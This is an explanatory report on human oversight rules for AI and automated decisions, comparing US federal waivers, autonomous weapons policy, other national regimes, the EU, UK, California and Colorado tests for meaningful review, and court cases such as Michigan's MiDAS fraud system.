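| Arrangement (illustrative figures) | Reviewers | Errors left per hour |
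|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 24 |
| Review of the flagged 5% | 3 | About 14 |
| Review of everything, reviewers correct 60% of errors | 60 | About 10 |
| Review of everything, reviewers correct 40% of errors | 60 | About 14 |

The lender would have to hire 57 more people to prevent about four more errors an hour, assuming they stay as alert as the first three. More than one in four flagged decisions is wrong, compared with one in fifty of all decisions, and reviewers who approve dozens of sound decisions in a row may stop looking closely. If their success rate fell from 60% to 42%, reviewing everything would correct no more errors than reviewing only the flagged cases.

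A decision gate on every case is therefore hard to justify here, but the lender could use one for some cases. It might hold every refusal until an officer approves it, since a wrongly refused applicant has more to lose than one who waits an hour. If the software refuses a quarter of applicants, this would take 15 reviewers. Reviewing only refusals would not protect people who are given loans they can't repay.

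The lender can either hold each flagged decision until someone reviews it or let it take effect and send an alert. On these figures, the same three reviewers correct the same ten errors either way. Holding decisions lets them correct the errors before applicants are affected, but it also delays the roughly 43 applicants an hour whose flagged decisions were right. It is therefore better where a delay does little harm, as with a mortgage application. An alert makes more sense where waiting is itself harmful and the lender can undo a mistake.

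Neither arrangement helps with the seven errors an hour that the software never flags. The lender needs later review for these. A fourth reviewer who reads 20 randomly chosen unflagged decisions an hour would find only about five errors in a 40-hour week. She would correct very few cases, but her work would give the lender an estimate of what the flags miss. She might also notice that the missed errors all involve self-employed applicants, and the vendor could then change the trigger.

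Three reviewers are also too few. Reviewing 60 flags an hour takes all their time, so if the flags double for one hour, 60 cases go unreviewed and the reviewers never catch up. With four people on flagged cases, the backlog would be 40 and would clear in two hours. The lender also has to decide in advance what happens to cases in the backlog. If they take effect automatically after a time limit, the gate becomes an alert when the software is behaving most strangely.

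The calculation leaves out the mistakes that reviewers introduce. If they wrongly change 5% of the correct decisions among the flagged cases, they create about two new errors an hour, which cancels a fifth of the gain.

In this example the vendor designs the flags and the lender hires the reviewers, so neither controls the result alone. The draft has clauses on when a provider can leave oversight measures to the deployer and on limits to residual risk in that case. A vendor that counted on three attentive reviewers would presumably have to tell the lender.

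### Testing the people as well as the button

The lender can count its decisions and time its reviews, but it has to run tests to learn what share of errors the flags catch and what share the reviewers correct. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts two ways to check compliance. An assessor can use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. Alternatively, researchers can have people supervise the system for a set period and measure whether they detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and override them accurately. The lender would get the same checklist result whether its reviewers corrected 60% of the errors they saw or 6%.

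The draft standard has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. The testing clause appears to go further than Article 14, which covers only awareness. It could matter a great deal if the final text specifies who takes part in the test and what result is good enough. A vendor could start by giving loan officers past applications with known outcomes, some with a wrong recommendation added, and comparing their decisions with those of officers who saw no recommendations.

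## What do governments outside the EU require, and when do they waive it?

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act for private companies, though California and Colorado have their own laws on automated decisions. Federal agencies do have detailed rules. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, issued them on 3 April 2025 in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually known by its number, M-25-21. The memorandum gave agencies a year to bring "high-impact" AI up to a minimum standard or stop using it. It gives the public no rights, so someone whom an agency's software wrongly flagged for fraud presumably could not sue the agency just for ignoring the memorandum's requirements.

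### When is AI "high-impact"?

AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, privacy, health, public safety, and access to jobs, housing, credit or government services. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact in 15 categories of use. One includes detecting fraud against government services, so the presumption would apply to a tool that a federal agency uses to flag disability benefit claims that look fraudulent. Others cover federal hiring, biometric identification by law enforcement, and robots that could seriously injure someone.

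An official can rebut the presumption by notifying the agency's chief AI officer in writing that a particular use does not meet the definition, for example because the output is not a principal basis for any decision. A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, but in practice what the human does can greatly affect whether the use meets the definition.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, applied the test to recruitment in August 2026. Under OPM's *Use of artificial intelligence in the federal hiring process*, AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. OPM reasons that this review gives the decision its own justification. According to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026), OPM concludes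 that AI used to evaluate applicants is not high-impact in most cases.

A federal agency could therefore let software assess candidates and recommend whom to hire without following the minimum practices, as long as an official does this review. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a very similar tool would count as high-risk.

OPM's reasoning depends on officials reviewing each case independently. If they usually accept the software's recommendation, that recommendation was the principal basis for the decision. But an agency that has classified the tool as not high-impact no longer has to monitor it, so it may never find out whether this is happening. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Alder that a tool can have a significant effect on an outcome and still escape the high-impact label. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked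 on the Biden administration's AI policies, would prefer to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. She argues that this is much easier to determine, as reported in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

### What agencies must do

For a high-impact use, an agency must test the AI before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and let users and the public give feedback. Two further requirements deal directly with human oversight and human review.

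The agency must ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases". It must also give the AI a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". The fraud tool's fail-safe might send every claim to staff if the tool loses its connection to the tax records. OMB leaves each agency to work out what oversight is suitable, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act lists the powers an overseer must have.

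People affected by an AI-enabled decision must also have access to "timely human review" and a chance to appeal any negative effects, "when appropriate". Agencies may extend an existing appeals process to AI decisions, so a benefits agency with an appeals office might have little to add. However, a year-long appeal would hardly be timely for someone whose payments have stopped.

These requirements do not amount to a general decision gate, so the fraud tool could suspend payments on its own and still comply if staff supervised it effectively and claimants could quickly get a person to look at their case. The memorandum does require one human approval before the tool goes into use. An official must read any comments from a reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the tool, then sign the impact assessment to accept the risk. The agency can hold that official accountable for deploying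 the tool, but not for each suspended payment.

If a high-impact use did not comply by 3 April 2026, the agency had to "safely discontinue" it. Switching off software that controls a building's fire doors, for example, could be dangerous unless something else takes over. An agency must also have a plan to suspend high-impact AI that performs badly, and must permanently stop using it if the agency cannot adequately reduce the risks.

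### Safety mechanisms that cannot wait for approval

Human approval can be the wrong requirement when an AI has to act quickly. A footnote to OMB's fail-safe rule gives the example of an AI-enabled safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm. Requiring a person to approve its activation would not be practicable, but the agency must still decide what oversight and accountability are appropriate.

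For example, software in a federal laboratory might close a gas valve as soon as it detects a leak. If it had to wait for an engineer to answer the phone, the building could fill with gas. The laboratory could let the software close the valve, alert the engineer, and require her to inspect the room before anyone reopens the valve. It could also review every closure at the end of the month to find out how often the software was wrong.

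The laboratory doesn't need a waiver for this, because the fail-safe rule applies only where practicable. It also doesn't have to show that the later checks protect people as well as prior approval would. That would be easy to show for the gas valve, because waiting for approval would defeat the purpose and closing the valve by mistake does little damage. The footnote is a much weaker argument for letting the fraud tool suspend payments without approval, because a few hours' delay would rarely cost the agency much, while a wrongful suspension could leave a claimant unable to pay her rent.

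### Waivers and pilots

The chief AI officer can waive one or more of the minimum practices for a specific application, in coordination with other relevant officials. This requires a written determination, based on a risk assessment of the particular system and its context, that one of two grounds applies:

- meeting the requirement would increase risks to safety or rights overall;
- meeting it would create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations.

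The first ground resembles equivalence in that the officer has to compare the risks with and without the measure. If a proposed fail-safe would freeze all disability payments whenever the tool malfunctioned, she might well conclude that claimants were safer without it. But she would not have to replace it with another safeguard.

The second ground requires no such comparison of the risks to claimants. An agency short of caseworkers might argue that human review of every flag would halt benefit payments. Such shortages do occur. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager at the Department of Agriculture, said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would let AI agents work without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the agency had a good risk management framework and monitored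 its networks continuously.

Rojas was describing what he thinks his department can afford, not announcing a waiver. His department would rarely need one, because the minimum practices apply only to high-impact uses. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which is based on OMB data, lists just four of the department's 162 reported AI uses as high-impact.

The chief AI officer can't delegate waiver decisions to subordinates. The officer must certify every year that each waiver is still valid, reassess it if conditions change significantly, and report to OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking it. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver and its justification. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) set a deadline of 3 April 2026 for the first summaries. Even if an agency keeps a use secret, it must publish how many uses have a waiver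 and how many requirements it has waived for each.

An agency doesn't need a waiver to exempt a pilot from the minimum practices. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the chief AI officer must certify that it may go ahead. People who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in or out "when possible", and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. OMB doesn't set a maximum length or number of people, so an agency could call a two-year trial in three states a pilot without clearly breaking the rule.

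The Department of Homeland Security has given its chief AI officer a broader waiver power. Its new AI directive, which took effect in September 2026, lets the officer waive any of its requirements, including bans on particular uses, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. One ban covers improper large-scale surveillance. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that the officer can lift that ban without independent review from the privacy or civil rights offices, notice to Congress or the public, or an expiry date.

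A waiver under the directive must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy, so the officer should still need one of OMB's two grounds to waive a minimum practice for high-impact AI. The broader power matters more for rules that exist only in the department's directive. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts that the consistency condition will restrain the officer much, because a capable officer could always assemble a justification.

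### What agencies have published since the deadline

US federal agencies listed 3,611 AI uses in their inventories for 2025 and classified 445 of them, or about 12%, as high-impact. The entries for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information on safeguards, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (15 April 2026). Outsiders can't tell from a blank field whether the safeguard itself is missing.

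AI Analytics counted the answers for each safeguard in the file that OMB published in April:

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

These figures make compliance look worse than it was, because agencies have to answer the questions only for uses they have fully deployed. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, has 215 high-impact uses in the file but had deployed only 90 by its April update. Even among the 128 uses with an answer about appeals, though, only one in eight had a process in place.

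FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, asked 28 agencies in April what they had done to comply. Veterans Affairs had completed the safeguard fields for all 90 deployed uses and retired four others or moved them back to development, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that no independent review was complete. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had neither replied nor posted an update.

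Hardly any agencies reported a waiver. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The waiver covers independent review, not human oversight. It is puzzling because the department classifies the tool as not high-impact, so the requirement would not have applied anyway.

Agencies can avoid the requirements more easily by deciding that a use is not high-impact than by granting a waiver. According to FedScoop, they did this for 110 uses in categories presumed to be high-impact, and many said the output was not a principal basis for a decision. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had classified as affecting rights or safety under the previous administration's rules but did not treat as high-impact in 2025. Nine were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Some of these decisions may be right,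 since the test changed.

A waiver has to be renewed every year, while a decision that a use is not high-impact lasts until the chief AI officer revisits it. The decision also exempts the use from all the minimum practices at once. Agencies are supposed to publish a justification for it, as they are for a waiver, but they don't always. In July 2026, Customs and Border Protection reclassified an app that travellers use to verify their identity as not high-impact. The agency gave no reason and deleted the safeguard information it had already published, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

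The same inventory shows how an agency can use the exemption for pilots. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved its licence plate reader from "deployed" back to "pilot" and removed the safeguard fields, although the tool had been operating since September 2025. FedScoop found no explanation of how the pilot was limited. The Transportation Security Administration, by contrast, reclassified a screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards, but marked an appeal process as "not applicable". Bowman pointed out that a mistake by this tool could stop someone from travelling or get them detained.

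OMB can ask an agency to account for its classifications, and inspectors general can examine them. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses by April. In September, its inspector general called for better classification of such uses (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*).

### Autonomous weapons

M-25-21 does not apply to AI that is part of a national security system. For autonomous weapons, the main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and revised on 25 January 2023. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) still cited it and any successor guidance as the relevant policy.

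The 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The department must design such weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording doesn't require a person to approve each target. In a 2018 paper for international talks, the United States explained that the appropriate level depends on the weapon, the operational context and even the function within the weapon. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to activate a system, and then let it select among the targets it finds.

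The directive also requires an activated weapon to complete its attack within a period and an area consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the attack or seek further input from the operator. For example, a drone sent to destroy radar stations within a 20-kilometre zone over the next hour should not keep searching once the hour is up. Operators must also have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions.

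Senior US defence officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the weapons enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Some systems are exempt, such as a ship's defences against incoming missiles, if an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. The reasoning resembles that of OMB's footnote on safety mechanisms. Missiles may arrive too fast for a sailor to approve each interception, but the sailor can still watch the system and shut it off.

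The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The weapon still needs a legal review, and the rule on human judgment still applies, but fewer senior officials check whether the design meets that rule before soldiers use the weapon.

No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva, where a single government can block consensus. A group of experts there had a mandate to propose elements of an agreement, binding or not, by 2026. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold additional consultations in New York, and the Secretary-General has called for a binding treaty by 2026.

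### South Korea, Canada, China and the Council of Europe

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the EU model because it applies to private companies. Article 34 requires businesses that provide high-impact AI, or products and services that use it, to arrange for human management and supervision. High-impact areas include health care, energy, loan screening and hiring. The act doesn't list powers such as override or stop, so most of the detail has to come from secondary rules and guidance.

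South Korea's penalties are mild. If a company fails to supervise its AI, the science ministry can order it to correct the problem, and can fine it up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, only if it ignores the order. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

Article 34 also treats a company as having met the duty if it has already taken corresponding measures under another law, in the way a presidential decree specifies. A hospital software company, for example, might be able to rely on the measures it takes under medical device law. The act excludes AI used only for national defence or security, within limits set by decree.

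Canada has the clearest decision gate. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued by the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, took effect on 1 April 2019, and federal departments had to comply by 1 April 2020. It covers technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", so a department can't avoid it by arguing that its software only makes recommendations. This scope is close to the test Friedler would prefer in the United States.

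Each department completes a questionnaire that assigns its system one of four impact levels. At Levels I and II, where effects are minor or moderate and usually reversible, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points and a person must make the final decision. A system that renews fishing permits might decide alone, while one that ends disability pensions would probably need an official to make each decision. In addition to the human decision, a Level IV system needs the Treasury Board's approval before the department starts using it.

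Like the Polish employment advisers, an official at Level III may still lack the time to question what the software recommends. The directive also requires training and ways for people to challenge decisions, which may catch some of the resulting mistakes.

China has no single law on human oversight of AI, and its rules on particular uses differ in strength. Under Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 1 November 2021, a person can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights and interests, and can refuse a decision made solely by automated means. A bank may therefore let software alone reject a loan application unless the applicant objects, whereas Canada's rule applies whether or not anyone complains. The law does not list exceptions to this right for contracts and consent, as the GDPR does. Serious violations can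 cost a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

Chinese courts have a stricter rule. In a December 2022 opinion, the Supreme People's Court stated that AI may assist judges but may not decide cases in their place, however advanced the technology becomes, and that the judge remains responsible for the judgment.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024, binds states but lets them choose how to comply. Article 8 requires them to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and risks, but doesn't specify that a human must carry out the oversight. Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards for people when AI significantly affects their human rights. According to the non-binding explanatory report, these should include human review before or after a decision. The convention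 enters into force only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members.

A state that joins the convention must apply it to its public authorities. For private companies, the state can apply the convention's obligations directly or take other appropriate measures. It does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, though those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence.

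The two US rules are the most explicit about who can waive a requirement for a particular system and on what grounds. The other governments' rules rely mainly on limits and exclusions written into their texts.

| Rule | Human role | Exceptions and who decides |
|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Suitable oversight; human review and appeal when appropriate | Agency's chief AI officer grants waivers and certifies pilots |
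| US Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate human judgment over the use of force | Deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Human management and supervision of high-impact AI | Corresponding measures under other laws count; defence and security uses excluded by decree |
| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Final human decision at Levels III and IV | No final human decision needed at Levels I and II; systems still in testing excluded |
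| China, Personal Information Protection Law | Right to refuse a solely automated decision | Applies only to decisions with a major effect |
| Council of Europe convention | Adequate oversight; procedural safeguards | Each state decides how to cover companies and whether to include national security |

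## When does a person's part in a decision count as meaningful?

A supermarket chain that uses software to screen job applicants can ask a recruiter to confirm every rejection. A person has made the decision if she considers each application, but the rejection may still count as solely automated if she clicks "confirm" without looking. The EU, the UK, California and Colorado each have a test for human involvement. All four require that the reviewer be able to change the outcome, but they differ on when she must look at a case and what she must read.

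### The EU test

Article 22 of the GDPR, as reproduced in Fieldfisher's *Article 22*, gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The article doesn't define "solely" or specify how much training, time or information a reviewer needs.

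Europe's national data protection authorities set out criteria for meaningful involvement in joint guidelines, which they revised in February 2018. A person who routinely applies the software's results without actually influencing the outcome doesn't meet them. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record how far people take part and at what stage. The guidelines don't bind courts, but the authorities that wrote them also enforce the GDPR.

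On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, in a package on data law separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new text would list the situations in which organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. A decision could also be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. Like the current wording, the new text would not define human involvement. As of early December 2026, Parliament and the Council do not appear to have adopted the proposal, so the current wording still applies.

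### The UK test

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but has since replaced it. The new rules have applied since 5 February 2026, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley. Under Article 22A, in the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, but the article names no other factor. The government can make regulations about which kinds of involvement count as meaningful, with Parliament's approval.

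A nominal review has different consequences in the EU and the UK. In the EU, the supermarket may not let software alone reject applicants unless one of the three exceptions applies. In the UK it generally may, as long as the decision doesn't use sensitive data such as health records and applicants have safeguards, including a way to contest the result.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should have the discretion and authority to change the decision, and enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. The reviewer should also consider the relevant data, and must do so before the decision takes effect.

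These criteria apply to every decision about a person, so spot checks aren't enough. In the earlier example under the AI Act, someone at the supermarket read a random sample of low-ranked applications every week. That might be a good way to find faults in the tool, but under the draft guidance the applicants outside the sample would still have received solely automated decisions. Designing the system doesn't count as meaningful involvement either, because the designers finish their work before anyone applies.

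The draft guidance also gives an example of sufficient involvement. A clocking-in system flags that an employee has repeatedly been late, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The employer should keep a record of what the manager did.

The guidance does not appear to be final yet. The consultation ran until 29 May, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). On 13 November, *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), the regulator's report on online advertising, still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code on AI and automated decisions is to follow, and a call for evidence will inform it (Rijo, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, 2026).

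### California's three-part test

California's final regulation on automated decisions applies from 1 January 2027. It covers only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million, that use software's output to make a significant decision, such as whom to hire, without human involvement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

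The regulation sets no minimum time for analysing the output, but according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, a set of replies to public comments, the analysis includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it. Some commenters wanted the test to require only that a reviewer be equipped to analyse outputs when appropriate, not that she review each one. The agency rejected this, but added that she does not have to review "all" information.

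Other commenters feared that companies would escape the rules by adding minimal human involvement. They said businesses had already avoided New York City's law on hiring software this way. The agency replied that a business cannot "self-certify out of coverage". That is legally correct, but in practice each business is the first to judge whether its own reviewers are doing enough. If it wrongly decides that they are, it won't send applicants the notice that would tell them about the software, and the applicants will have little reason to complain.

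### Colorado's review on request

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which also applies from 1 January 2027, has a more demanding definition. "Meaningful human review" requires a trained person with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must consider relevant, available "primary evidence" and must not "default to the system output". The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it. For a job application, the primary evidence would presumably include the CV and the applicant's answers, but not the system's score.

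Colorado uses this definition for a different purpose. In the EU, the UK and California, an employer can avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a person review each case properly. In Colorado, the law applies if the software "materially influences" the decision, even if a person makes it. A rejected applicant can request meaningful human review afterwards, but the employer has to offer it only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

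The quality of the original decision-maker's work can still affect whether the law applies. The state attorney general's draft rules of 6 October 2026 would presume material influence if the decision-maker reviewed an output about the person and reached a result consistent with it. The employer could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that she had independently reviewed substantial information. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool, but the employer has the records of what she read, so it seems reasonable to ask the employer for them.

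According to the law firm Seyfarth, the draft rules would also require the review on request to be staffed and documented, with an independent reviewer where feasible. Crenshaw argues that this goes too far because the act requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override. His summary of the act omits the reviewer's duties to consider primary evidence and not to default to the system's output.

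Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules before 1 January 2027, according to his office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. He held a hearing on 26 October but does not appear to have adopted final rules by early December. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general has said he will focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjust, though this statement does not bind him.

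Federal action does not appear to have blocked either state's rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. Colorado's act also faces some uncertainty from a private lawsuit. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement is suspended after Elon Musk's xAI sued in April over the act's predecessor, but it is unclear how far the suspension covers the new act. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still expected both states' rules to take effect on 1 January.

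### The four tests compared

| Element | EU guidelines | UK draft guidance | California regulation | Colorado act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can change the decision | Has discretion and authority to alter it | Can make or change it | Can approve, modify or override it |
| Competence | Competent to change the decision | Trained to understand the system's logic, limits and risks | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Trained to conduct the review |
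| Information | All relevant data | Relevant data and factors behind the decision | The output and other relevant information | Primary evidence, plus the output's main factors and limits |
| Timing | No fixed point, but must be able to influence the result | Before the decision takes effect | While making the decision | After an adverse outcome, on request |
| Independence from the output | No routine application of results | Active review, no rubber-stamping | Must analyse the output | Must not default to the output |

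The two American tests are in binding law, while most of the detail in the EU and UK columns comes from guidance that a court could reject.

The largest practical difference is timing. A Colorado employer has 30 days after rejecting an applicant to tell her about the software's role and her right to ask for a review. By then the employer may have hired someone else, so even an excellent review might not get her the job.

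None of the tests sets a minimum review time per case or a maximum rate of agreement with the software. Regulators have to infer from other evidence whether a reviewer thought about a case.

### What the UK regulator found at over 30 employers

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws on voluntary conversations with over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concludes that many employers using automated recruitment tools are probably making solely automated decisions.

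Most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions, according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*. They generally required hiring managers to review candidates' scores on a dashboard and select people for the next stage by hand. But they could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

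As a result, people mainly reviewed the candidates who needed it least. A manager would weigh up a successful candidate's answers, but someone with a low score could be rejected without anyone reading theirs. In one case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated.

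Working like this saves employers time. ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 roles, where spending five minutes on each application would take more than 830 hours. The ICO does let employers filter out some people without any review, such as those who answer "no" when asked if they have the right to work in the UK. The ICO doesn't consider the result a "decision" because the software only enforces a fixed rule and doesn't evaluate anyone.

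Many employers had not put the required safeguards in place because they didn't think they were automating decisions. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection, which the ICO called a good basis to build on. Only a few regularly checked results for bias.

The review was not an audit, and employers that volunteer to talk to a regulator may not be typical. The ICO also examined the employers' processes rather than their outcomes, so the review can't show how many good applicants were rejected.

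Even so, the findings cast doubt on what companies report about themselves. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and 2% reported no oversight. In another survey, 1% of UK businesses said they used automated decision-making. The ICO infers that many systems retain some human involvement, but the recruitment review suggests that some of these businesses are automating decisions without realising it.

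### A recruiter with 20 seconds per applicant

Suppose the supermarket's tool recommends rejecting 900 applicants for a store manager's job. A recruiter spends 20 seconds on each, or five hours in total. She accepts 891 of the recommendations (99%) and overturns nine. She understands the tool, can reverse any result without asking anyone, and looks at each case before the rejection email goes out.

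She therefore has authority and competence under all four tests. Her timing is also right under every test except Colorado's, where timing matters less. If the emails went out before her review, or if she needed a director's permission to disagree, the chain would probably fail the EU, UK and California tests however long she spent reviewing.

Whether her part counts as meaningful depends on what she looks at. If her screen shows only a red score, she isn't considering the relevant data, and her part isn't meaningful under any of the tests. If it shows the whole application, the case is harder to judge. At a normal reading speed of about 240 words a minute, she can read 80 words in 20 seconds. That may be enough to see that someone has never worked in a shop, but not to weigh up a two-page CV.

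In the UK, most of the 891 rejections would probably count as solely automated. Her 20 seconds are closer to the glance in the ICO's case study than to its example of good practice, in which a recruiter reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers and can also consult their CVs. The tool's heavy use of profiling also weighs against a finding of meaningful involvement. But the ICO assesses involvement candidate by candidate, so the nine people she saved from rejection may well have had meaningful review, as may any rejected applicants whose files she actually considered.

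The EU guidelines probably lead to the same result, since she can hardly consider all the relevant data in that time. The nine reversals, which the chain could cite as proof that she has actual influence, show that she can disagree but not that she considered the other 891. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that a score can itself be an automated decision if its recipient draws strongly on it, which further weakens the chain's position.

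California's test depends on whether she "analysed" the output and other relevant information. The chain could argue that she doesn't have to read everything and that 20 seconds is enough for a short application form. For a longer application, it would be hard to show that she had spent the necessary time.

In Colorado, the tool almost certainly influences these decisions materially. Under the October draft, the attorney general would presume that it did for all 891 rejections, and the chain would struggle to show that the reviewer had independently reviewed substantial information. Her quick look doesn't break the law by itself. But if a rejected applicant asks for a human review, another 20-second look at the score doesn't count as one. The chain could argue that a fuller review isn't commercially reasonable, which would be more convincing if all 891 applicants asked than if five did.

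The 99% agreement rate is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't settle whether the recruiter's part is meaningful. If the tool rejects only people with no management experience, a careful recruiter might agree with it almost every time. In 2019 the ICO said that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system *and* cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs (quoted in Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, 2019).

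The chain could investigate by giving other recruiters 200 of the 900 applications that the tool recommended rejecting, without showing them the recommendation. If they would interview 30 of the 200 applicants, but the first recruiter overrode the tool's recommendation for only two, she is probably deferring to the tool. If they would interview two or three, the tool and the recruiters agree. That result would support the chain's claim that its rejections are sound, but the chain would still need logs showing that she opened the applications, because a rejection can be correct even if nobody considered the application.

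## How have courts judged human review that was nominal or absent?

Courts have ruled on human review in disputes over unemployment benefits, taxi drivers' accounts, bank loans, passenger data, prison sentences and police cameras. They applied different laws, from the GDPR to the American guarantee of due process. Hardly any had to decide how well a reviewer did the job. More often they asked whether the person affected had a fair hearing, or whether an organisation could prove its claims about its staff.

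### Fraud findings that nobody checked

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for benefit fraud. When a claimant's records didn't match an employer's, the system sent her a questionnaire. If she didn't reply within ten days, or picked the wrong answer, it recorded a finding of fraud without staff review. She then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and the agency could take the money from her wages and tax refunds. Many claimants never saw the questionnaire because it went to an online account they had stopped using.

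The agency ended automatic fraud findings in August 2015. It later reviewed about 40,000 findings that the software had made alone and concluded that 85% were wrong. Among roughly 22,600 findings in which staff were involved to some degree, 44% were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the difference in error rates doesn't measure the effect of staff involvement. Still, that involvement didn't make the findings reliable.

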